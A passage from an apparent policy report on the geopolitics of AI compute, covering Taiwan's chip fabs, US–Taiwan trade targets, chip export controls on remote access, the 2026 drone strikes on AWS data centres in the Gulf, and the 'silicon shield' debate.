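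This gap matters less for AI than for phones, because designers of AI accelerators have usually waited until a process was a few years old before using it. Nvidia designed Blackwell for a 4-nanometre process, which is already in use in Arizona. Losing Taiwan's researchers would do more lasting damage. Wei says that developing a new process, building capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Overseas fabs could keep making their existing chips, but their next generation might be very late.

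### The trade deal and the 40% target

The United States wants chip fabrication to move there faster than TSMC plans. In January 2026 it signed a trade deal with Taiwan, which the US Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* summarises. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States will cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and let companies that build chip plants in America import some chips free of any future semiconductor tariff.

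That allowance depends on what a company builds. Suppose a chipmaker is building an American fab that will make 100,000 chips a year. During construction, it may import 2.5 times that capacity, or 250,000 chips, without paying the tariff. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity, or 150,000 chips. The company can still supply the American market with 250,000 chips in total, but 100,000 of them (40%) now come from its American fab.

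Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has repeatedly set a goal of 40%, but not always of the same thing. In January 2026 he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States, and said tariffs on Taiwan would probably rise to 100% if that did not happen. In February the goal was a 40% share of leading-edge manufacturing by the time the administration leaves office, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026). At the Arizona ceremony in December the goal was 40%, and later 50%, of the cutting-edge chips that Americans use, up from less than 2% when Trump took office, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

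Moving 40% of Taiwan's production of the most advanced chips to the United States would be much harder than making 40% of the advanced chips Americans use. Taiwan makes about 90% of these chips, so the first target would put about 36% of world output in the United States. If Americans use 60% of them (an invented figure), the second would require only 24%.

Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief tariff negotiator, called moving 40% of the island's chipmaking capacity "impossible". Cheng argued that Taiwan had built its network of chip companies over decades and could not relocate it, but could expand in America while still growing at home. According to Asia Financial's *Taiwan Says it Won't Move 40% Chipmaking or Advanced Tech to US*, Cheng also said that companies would invest abroad only after setting up factories in Taiwan and confirming that they could mass-produce there.

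Taiwan's government expects a much slower shift. In January 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, forecast that Taiwan would have 85% of the two countries' combined capacity for 5-nanometre and newer chips in 2030 and 80% in 2036, with the United States having the rest. The forecast may be a little low for the United States, because Kung has an interest in reassuring Taiwanese voters and made it before TSMC added four plants to its Arizona plans in July. Still, TSMC has 13 fabs and packaging plants on the way in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, so Taiwan's capacity is growing as Arizona's does.

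The administration looks unlikely to meet the American goal on its own schedule, because fabs take years to build and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A fab that TSMC began in late 2026 would open in late 2029 even if it took only three years, so only TSMC's first three Arizona fabs can contribute much before the term ends. Intel and Samsung would have to supply most of the rest.

The deal might speed up fab construction if the tariff gave companies a strong enough reason to build. But it sets no date for the $250 billion, as Focus Taiwan reported in January, and lets the companies decide the pace. The chip tariff was still unsettled in September, when Lutnick said one was coming for companies that do not make chips in America, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). TSMC attributes its expansion mainly to demand from American customers, who would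 presumably want the chips with or without a tariff.

In the earlier worked example, the attacker attacked immediately only when the target's share of output was about to fall from 90% to 40% within a year. Kung forecasts that Taiwan will lose only a few points of its share by 2030, and even Lutnick's most ambitious goal would take about three years to reach.

### Licensing a process

Licensing a process can be faster than building a fab, but TSMC does not offer licences. It seems flexible about who owns a building, but not about who learns its methods. Wei said in April that TSMC would not outsource production to other contract chipmakers. In October, TSMC was discussing a role in Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in. Musk had written "we will build and run the fab", with TSMC at most subletting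 part of it, according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

A process licence usually covers the sequence of manufacturing steps with their settings, the rules that chip designers have to follow, and some training. The licensee still has to buy the tools, which may have a long waiting list, and learn how to get a good yield. Engineers cannot fully write down much of that skill, and some of it is specific to particular machines.

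Licensing another company's process can work well, as Samsung's agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, shows. GlobalFoundries had been developing its own 14-nanometre process but dropped it in April 2014 and licensed Samsung's. The two companies matched their materials and machine settings so that customers could send the same design to either one. AMD was selling graphics chips made at GlobalFoundries' plant in New York State by mid-2016, a little over two years after the agreement. GlobalFoundries had a big head start because it already owned a modern fab with experienced staff.

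GlobalFoundries did not learn from the licence how to develop the next process. It tried to develop a 7-nanometre process itself, but gave up in August 2018 and stopped competing at the leading edge. A country that licensed one generation of TSMC's technology could end up in the same position, with a fab that was useful for several years and then fell steadily behind.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, started with much less. In December 2022 it agreed to license a 2-nanometre process from IBM, and it sent well over a hundred engineers to IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, to learn it. It also had to build a fab in Hokkaido. Rapidus showed its first working transistors in July 2025 and aimed to start mass production in 2027. If it meets that target, it will have taken more than four years to get from licence to mass production, about as long as TSMC takes to build and start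 a fab. IBM also had less to teach about yield than Samsung did, because it had sold its chip factories in 2015 and had made 2-nanometre chips only in the laboratory.

Licensees sometimes overtake the companies they learned from. Taiwan's chip industry began in 1976, when a government research institute licensed a process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States for training. TSMC grew out of that institute in 1987, and RCA no longer makes chips. Taiwanese officials know this history well, which may help explain why they are careful about exporting new processes.

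If a country lost access to Taiwan, even an experienced chipmaker with a fab ready would need about two years to produce its first chips under an emergency licence, judging by GlobalFoundries' record.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that can make logic chips nearly as advanced as TSMC's best. Samsung has fabs in South Korea and is building one in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it agreed to make AI chips for Tesla there under a $16.5 billion contract. Intel started volume production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona later that year. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025.

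Customers cannot send a design made for TSMC to another chipmaker unchanged, because each company's process has its own design rules. Engineers have to redo much of the chip's layout and test it again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that switching would take about five years, including the time to prepare capacity, though he has an obvious reason to make it sound hard. Nvidia used Samsung for its main gaming chips in 2020 and went back to TSMC for the next generation two years later, so a large designer can change chipmakers between product generations if it plans ahead.

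Some analysts think customers are already doing so. One of them said on the same call that several American companies were talking to TSMC's rivals. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, suggested that TSMC had expanded too late and might be losing business to them. If so, the shortage of TSMC's chips is causing some of the diversification that governments are paying for. But Wei said in October that all of the AI chip customers were still working with TSMC. Samsung and Intel would need far more capacity to replace it.

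A sudden loss of Taiwan's fabs would make replacement capacity harder to build. Every surviving chipmaker would want extreme ultraviolet machines at once, and ASML sold only 44 in 2024. ASML is increasing production for 2028, but a chipmaker also needs people who can use the machines. TSMC built its Arizona site with help from hundreds of Taiwanese engineers, who might not be able to leave during a war. Governments could save some time by waiving permits and paying any price, as they did for vaccines in 2020. Even so, three to five years looks like a reasonable guess for a new fab, and replacing most of Taiwan's output would surely take longer.

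### China's substitutes

China is trying to build the same supply chain at home, mostly without TSMC's best chips or ASML's best machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, therefore prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has got further than many people expected. A Huawei phone released in August 2023 contained a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC began making such chips. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC's newest process was a clear improvement but still fell well short of the 5-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2020. SMIC therefore does not seem to be catching up with TSMC.

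Replacing the tools is harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters also reported that month that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. Such a rule slows expansion at first because some Chinese tools are worse, but it gives Chinese toolmakers customers to learn from.

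Memory is another weak point. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would put its own high-bandwidth memory in its accelerators from 2026. Until then it had relied largely on foreign memory, and on some foreign processors. TechInsights found a TSMC processor in a Huawei accelerator in 2024, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

China can make useful AI chips without the newest process, because it can link more of these weaker chips together and has abundant electricity to meet the higher power demand. It is therefore likely to become self-sufficient in mediocre accelerators years before it can match TSMC. The closer it gets to self-sufficiency, the less it would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

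### What a cut-off would cost

Stopping production would do more harm than it might seem, because most of the world's AI compute is very new. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Call the compute sold in the last twelve months S. The year before, sales were S/2.5, or 0.4S, and the year before that they were 0.16S. All the compute ever sold is then

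S(1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = S/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67S.

Chips sold in the last twelve months make up S/1.67S, or 60%, of the total. The true share is probably a few points higher, because sales grew even faster in 2023, so the total includes fewer old chips.

Let today's stock of compute be 1. If production continues as planned, the stock grows at the same rate as before, reaching 2.5 in one year, 6.25 in two and about 15.6 in three. If Taiwan's fabs stop today but the packaging plants survive, deliveries continue for about four months, so the stock grows to 2.5 to the power of one-third, or about 1.36, and stays there.

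If an attacker instead destroys half of all installed chips but leaves production alone, the stock falls to 0.5 at once. It then grows by the planned 1.5 over the next year to reach 2.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan stops, no production elsewhere | 54% | 22% | 9% |
| Taiwan stops, plants elsewhere make 10% of planned output | 59% | 30% | 18% |
| Taiwan stops, plants elsewhere make 40% of planned output | 73% | 53% | 45% |
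| Half of installed chips destroyed, production continues | 80% | 92% | 97% |

The percentages give the world's compute as a share of what was originally planned. Destroying half of the installed chips does more damage than losing production for the first eight months, and less after that. An attacker who expects AI to become decisive within months would therefore care more about data centres, while one who expects a race of several years would care more about fabs.

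The output in the table counts finished accelerators. As long as nearly all advanced packaging is in Taiwan, the first row is closer to the truth than the number of chips made in Arizona suggests. If the packaging plants stopped as well, deliveries would end almost at once, and after a year the world would have 40% of the planned compute.

These figures assume that sales would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Growth may be slower, in which case a cut-off would do less damage. The table also does not account for old chips wearing out, and it assumes that destroyed chips can be replaced as soon as new ones are available, although a missile that destroys the chips would probably wreck the building that housed them too. In every case, better software could offset some of the loss by getting more work out of the remaining chips.

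A cut-off would also change the balance between the United States and China. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the American stock stopped growing after four months while China's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. If China's stock only doubled each year, it would take a little over three years. Both estimates overstate how fast China would catch up, because TSMC also makes most of the chips smuggled there.

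## How cloud capacity moves, and what happened when it was attacked

Computing capacity can move abroad much faster than a fab can, whether a developer builds a data centre there, ships chips to an existing one or rents somebody else's. American companies have begun building data centres in the Persian Gulf, and Chinese companies rent a good deal of capacity in South-East Asia. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

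### Building, shipping and renting

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracked in January. A new fab takes three to five years.

Electricity is often the main constraint on new data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that "time to power", the wait for a working electricity supply, affects returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that in the United States a grid connection can take years in some places, counties have imposed moratoriums on new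 data centres, and bills for statewide bans are advancing in some states. Developers increasingly avoid the grid by building a power plant next to the data centre, though the gas turbines for these plants are also scarce. Even so, Brookings rates the American wait for power as one of the shortest in the world.

These delays also affect recovery from an attack. An owner whose substation survived would already have the land, the permits and the grid connection, so rebuilding might be quicker than starting again elsewhere. If the attack destroyed the substation, the owner could wait a long time for new transformers.

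Chips are easy to move. A single H100 is small enough to smuggle, as Brookings points out, and a legal shipment can go by air. But shipping chips is a fast way to recover only if a suitable empty data hall is ready.

A customer who rents only has to copy its model and data to the new machines. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, GLM-5.5, an unreleased model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.AI), has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 40 minutes. Finding a provider with enough idle chips would probably take much longer.

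AI models can be trained almost anywhere with enough power, because nobody is waiting for each result, but answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, works better close to the users. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request from Abu Dhabi to a server in Texas, some 13,000 kilometres away, needs at least 0.13 seconds for the round trip. That delay would be annoying in a spoken conversation but hardly noticeable when the model takes half a minute to write an answer. An attack on a training site would therefore interrupt a developer's project, while an attack on a site near users would mostly interrupt local businesses. But some sites do both kinds of work, and developers also run trained models to do research, which doesn't have to happen near customers.

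### Where the large sites are

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The foreign sites include two in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The table lists the five largest sites now running and, for comparison, one under construction in Abu Dhabi. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

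| Site | Main company | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (forecast for early 2028) | G42, for OpenAI | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 |

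The five running sites hold 28% of the power capacity that Epoch AI tracks. They also grow so quickly that an attacker would need to revise its target list constantly. Abilene is now about three times the size of the 295 megawatts listed in the Maryland and Sandia model of data centres as targets.

These figures are estimates, and the true power capacity is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In September the database covered about 44% of the world's AI compute. Smaller sites are harder to find, but Epoch AI, a non-profit, can easily find the big ones using permits, company statements and satellite pictures it can buy, so a government with its own satellites should be able to find them too.

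China's compute is smaller and harder to count. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Its authors strongly doubt that number is accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

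New capacity is still concentrating in the United States. The American share of newly supplied AI compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data. Plans for later years are more spread out. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power in new proposals for very large sites fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. Many proposed sites are never built, so the second trend is less certain.

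### American projects in the Gulf

In May 2025 President Trump announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati agreement included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the Saudi agreement came with more than $80 billion in investments between US and Saudi companies (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). By early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were together aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. That would be more than half the combined capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's database.

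Much less has been built so far. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the first 200 megawatts were on schedule to open in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the whole site as under construction on 23 November 2026. The satellite images that Epoch AI analysed showed two buildings partly complete and nothing running.

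The Gulf's advantages may be smaller than the announcements suggest. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Josh You doubts that the region was going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because the Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's economic output. Josh You also cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Companies may be building there partly to please investors, since the sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion.

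Egan supports the partnerships but wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with other partners getting less powerful systems. Stargate UAE would be a borderline case. Its planned compute is about twice what Abilene has now, but by 2028 Microsoft expects to run a site in Wisconsin with more than twice the power.

### Chinese models on foreign servers

Chinese companies rented chips abroad because they could not buy the best ones. As the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting counted.

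According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers these controls, had earlier advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. But in May 2026 BIS confirmed that exports of advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence since 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent an American chip in Malaysia more easily than it could own one.

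A new BIS rule closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 0.05% of Colossus 2's computing power.

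Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a job between buildings. The rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence whoever the customer is, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that BIS will judge each request individually.

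BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that the agency urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered these rentals all along, which must have alarmed companies that relied on its earlier advice.

The rule will probably hurt some Chinese developers much more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. A source told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, capacity in China could not make up the loss, and the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

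It will be hard to measure how much of any delay the rule causes, because American developers are also getting better at blocking distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. GLM-5.5 was already late in November, partly for that reason. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the limits on distillation to have an effect sooner, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while the limits on compute should matter more for the large training runs that produce new models.

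Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe. The rule applies there too, so Moonshot would need a provider that can get a licence or that stays below the threshold. Renting 700 chips from each of many unconnected providers would be a poor way to train a large model but could work for serving users.

If these forecasts are right, the United States can use a licence requirement to delay a Chinese developer by about six months without damaging anything. A government that can do this has less need of sabotage. Oscar Delaney used a delay of the same length as the mark of an effective Chinese attack on American AI. A licence requirement is also reversible, and it leaves the chips available to other customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

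Licence refusals become less effective as Washington uses them, because they cannot cut off Chinese developers that have switched to Huawei's chips at home. To stop those developers, an American government would have to consider cyberattacks or missile strikes on sites in China. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, China will be less vulnerable to American pressure, which is stabilising in the long run, but the United States will have fewer peaceful options.

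Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests another danger, which is that Chinese leaders who see their developers lose one source of compute at short notice may conclude that they will lose the others too. The United States has less reason for this worry because American developers do not depend on Chinese data centres. The rule is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it changes anything in Beijing beyond the developers' plans.

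### The strikes of 1 March 2026

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

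A drone can stop servers without destroying them. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to equipment, and in some places the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. At one UAE site, emergency services shut off all the electricity because of a fire, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026).

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. About 60 AWS services, including basic ones such as data storage, were down in the first hours, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Banks, payment systems, and ride-sharing and food-delivery companies had problems. Separate power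 supplies protect well against accidents, which rarely happen to two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both. The damage in Bahrain also affected the nearest AWS region that UAE customers might have used as a backup.

AWS warned on 2 March that recovery would be "prolonged", Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By late the next day the company was making progress at the UAE sites, according to AP. But services in the affected regions were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), so full recovery took more than ten days. It is unclear how much longer it took, or how many customers moved their work to other regions in the meantime. The number of customers who moved matters because cloud customers are supposed to recover from such an attack by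 switching regions. Those with up-to-date copies of their data elsewhere could have switched quickly, but those whose only copy was in the damaged buildings had to wait for AWS.

Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran also cited American support for the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry*. *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American armed forces use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them. Amazon could try to make its Gulf sites less attractive targets by keeping military work out of them, but Iran would have no way to verify that it had done so.

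### What the hosts and builders did next

The United States was already bombing Iran, so it is hard to identify any separate American response to the attack on the data centres. The Revolutionary Guards later threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire.

Gulf governments had expected closer ties with the United States to make them safer, but CSIS reports that they began to ask whether those ties had made them targets. Even so, by 12 March the UAE and Saudi Arabia had both said that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* predicts that they will keep building, because AI is too important to their economic plans to abandon.

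Investors may become more cautious about the Gulf. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects lenders to charge more for risk there and to favour places where data centres are easier to protect and insure. So far there is little sign of a retreat, and builders have continued work on Stargate UAE. Uptime Institute found that the share of proposed power for very large sites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% in 2025 to 21% in the first half of 2026. But that region is too broad to show what happened in the Gulf, and some of the proposals may date from before the war.

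The war also made data centres more expensive to run elsewhere. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised natural gas prices by about 70% in Europe and Asia by early April but hardly changed them in the United States. You thinks that data centres already in operation would keep running, since energy is a modest part of their costs, but that a 10–20% rise in total costs could end some planned ones. Those projects might then move to the United States. A war in the Gulf could therefore concentrate compute further in America even if no missile hit an AI data centre.

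The AWS sites that Iran struck were not AI data centres, as You points out, so the strikes did not interrupt any known training run or set back any AI developer. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop a rival from developing AI, and it had no comparable AI programme of its own. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a government would start a war over compute.

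Iran's attack in the Gulf is more useful as evidence of what happens to data centres once a war is under way. Iran was willing to attack commercial servers, and it succeeded with a small number of drones. The Middle East Institute adds that Russia and Ukraine also treated data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, both would have to expect such attacks, although neither could reach the other's homeland as easily as Iran could reach the Gulf.

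The sites' location also made them easier to attack. Iran was already firing at the Gulf states, so it had little more to lose by hitting a data centre there, and it could damage American property without attacking the United States itself. Foreign sites are a good reserve only if the host country would probably stay out of the war, or if the attacker is afraid to provoke that country.

### Who controls a data centre abroad, and who defends it

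A Brookings paper treats the location of frontier data centres as a strategic decision and lists several ways in which a foreign site can become a liability. It is the first of a series, mostly sets out questions for later papers, and does not estimate how likely each danger is. The project was funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world.

A foreign site operates under the host country's laws, which may let the host's government demand data from the operator or order changes to its work. Even a close ally may have rules that conflict with American interests. A site abroad may also be more exposed to spies and insiders who want to steal a model or tamper with it. Secret tampering might worry a developer more than a drone strike, because the developer would at least know about the strike.

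Another risk is that American developers could come to rely on a few foreign sites that would be slow and expensive to leave. The host governments could then use that reliance in a dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, although it doubts that data centres will become as concentrated.

The size of this problem depends on how much compute is abroad. If the Gulf reached You's limit of 10% of the world's AI data centres and then lost them all, the world's stock of compute would return to its earlier level in about six weeks, assuming it was still growing 2.5-fold a year. If half the stock were there, recovery would take about nine months. Taiwan's fabs would be much harder to replace. Losing even a small share of the world's compute could badly hurt a single developer, such as OpenAI if it moved much of its training to Abu Dhabi.

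Each side also depends on the other. A host government could seize the buildings, but it would then get no more American chips. The world's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a site without new chips would have 40% of its original share after one year and 16% after two. Seizing a data centre would therefore make most sense for a host that expected AI to become decisive very soon, or that had another supplier. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but its chips are still well behind American ones.

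Brookings also worries that the United States would take on new commitments to defend the countries where its data centres are. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* similarly argues that Gulf compute raises the stakes of a regional war. Oil once had a similar effect on American policy there. If an attack on Abu Dhabi also stopped an important American training run, a president would find it harder to stay out of the war.

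Such a commitment could make an attack less likely if the attacker believed it. Gulf governments may want American data centres partly for this reason. But it could also draw the United States into a war that began over something else, and it would give that war's combatants a reason to target AI. American data centres did not protect the UAE or Bahrain in March. Iran was already under American attack, though, and had much less to lose than a government at peace.

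Air defences, jammers and reinforced or underground buildings would help, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost $37.9 billion, while a long-range attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The host also cannot promise safety in a contract, because it does not control whether someone else attacks.

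Choosing a suitable host can reduce these problems. Egan suggests placing some frontier capacity in Britain and Australia, which would also relieve the shortage of power and permits in the United States. Both are far from Iran and already have defence treaties with Washington, so a data centre in either country would add little to what the United States has promised to defend.

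## Taiwan's chip industry as shield, target or neither

Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips partly makes up for this, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Others think this need makes the island a target, and still others think chips have little to do with whether China attacks. The three views have different implications for the fabs in Arizona.

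### The silicon shield

The term "silicon shield" comes from an article by the journalist Craig Addison, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, and American companies such as Dell, Cisco and IBM relied on its factories. Addison predicted that a Chinese attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies, and thought this made American intervention "highly probable". Addison compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, arguing that the war had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom. In the Taipei Times (2001), Addison called intervention "certain".

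Addison later extended the argument from what the United States would lose to what China would lose. During the 2000s, Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone production to the mainland. Addison recalls on the industry website SemiWiki that the 2009 documentary Addison made argued that China would hold back because a war would badly damage its own economy. This earlier relocation changed how the shield was supposed to work by giving China a bigger stake in Taiwanese companies.

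People who believe in the shield today usually rely on both arguments. Denny Roy notes in Asia Times that China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan. On the American side, Benard and Feith, in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, describe the island as much more than a bargaining chip because it is at the centre of the AI supply chain. If they are right, the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan, but China also has a strong reason to cut off its chips.

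There is not much evidence that the shield has ever deterred anyone. China has not invaded, but there are many other possible reasons. When China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, which Addison thinks were partly there to protect the island's exports. But President Truman had also sent a fleet to protect Taiwan in June 1950, decades before it had a chip industry. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) makes a similar historical point and calls the shield a myth.

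The history shows that the United States had other reasons to defend Taiwan, but chips could still add to them. Roy thinks chips strengthen the case for those who already consider the island strategically important, but may not be enough to persuade anyone else. He is unsure that the Trump administration sees the island that way. If it does not, the administration would have to decide whether chips alone were worth a war with a nuclear power.

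### What new fabs abroad do to the shield

Moving fabs out of Taiwan would not necessarily reduce China's own losses from a war over the island, although it is usually assumed to weaken both parts of the shield. A fab in Arizona would survive the war, but the United States would be unlikely to let it sell chips to China during the fighting. China's losses would fall mainly if the new capacity were in China or in a country that would keep trading with it.

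The inference is stronger for America's motive to defend the island. Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested in 2023 that the United States should abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) also expect that the United States would be less willing to pay for Taiwan's defence if it made enough chips itself. They do not object to a TSMC fab in Arizona, but they oppose any attempt to reproduce the whole supply chain in America.

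Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has argued almost the reverse, that America could not protect Taiwan if it depended on the island for nearly all its chips. Roy finds this unconvincing, because a chip shortage would affect weapons production only months or years later. An F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build, and the United States would fight the first weeks of a war with the aircraft it already had. Lutnick's argument is stronger for a long war, in which both sides would need to replace their losses.

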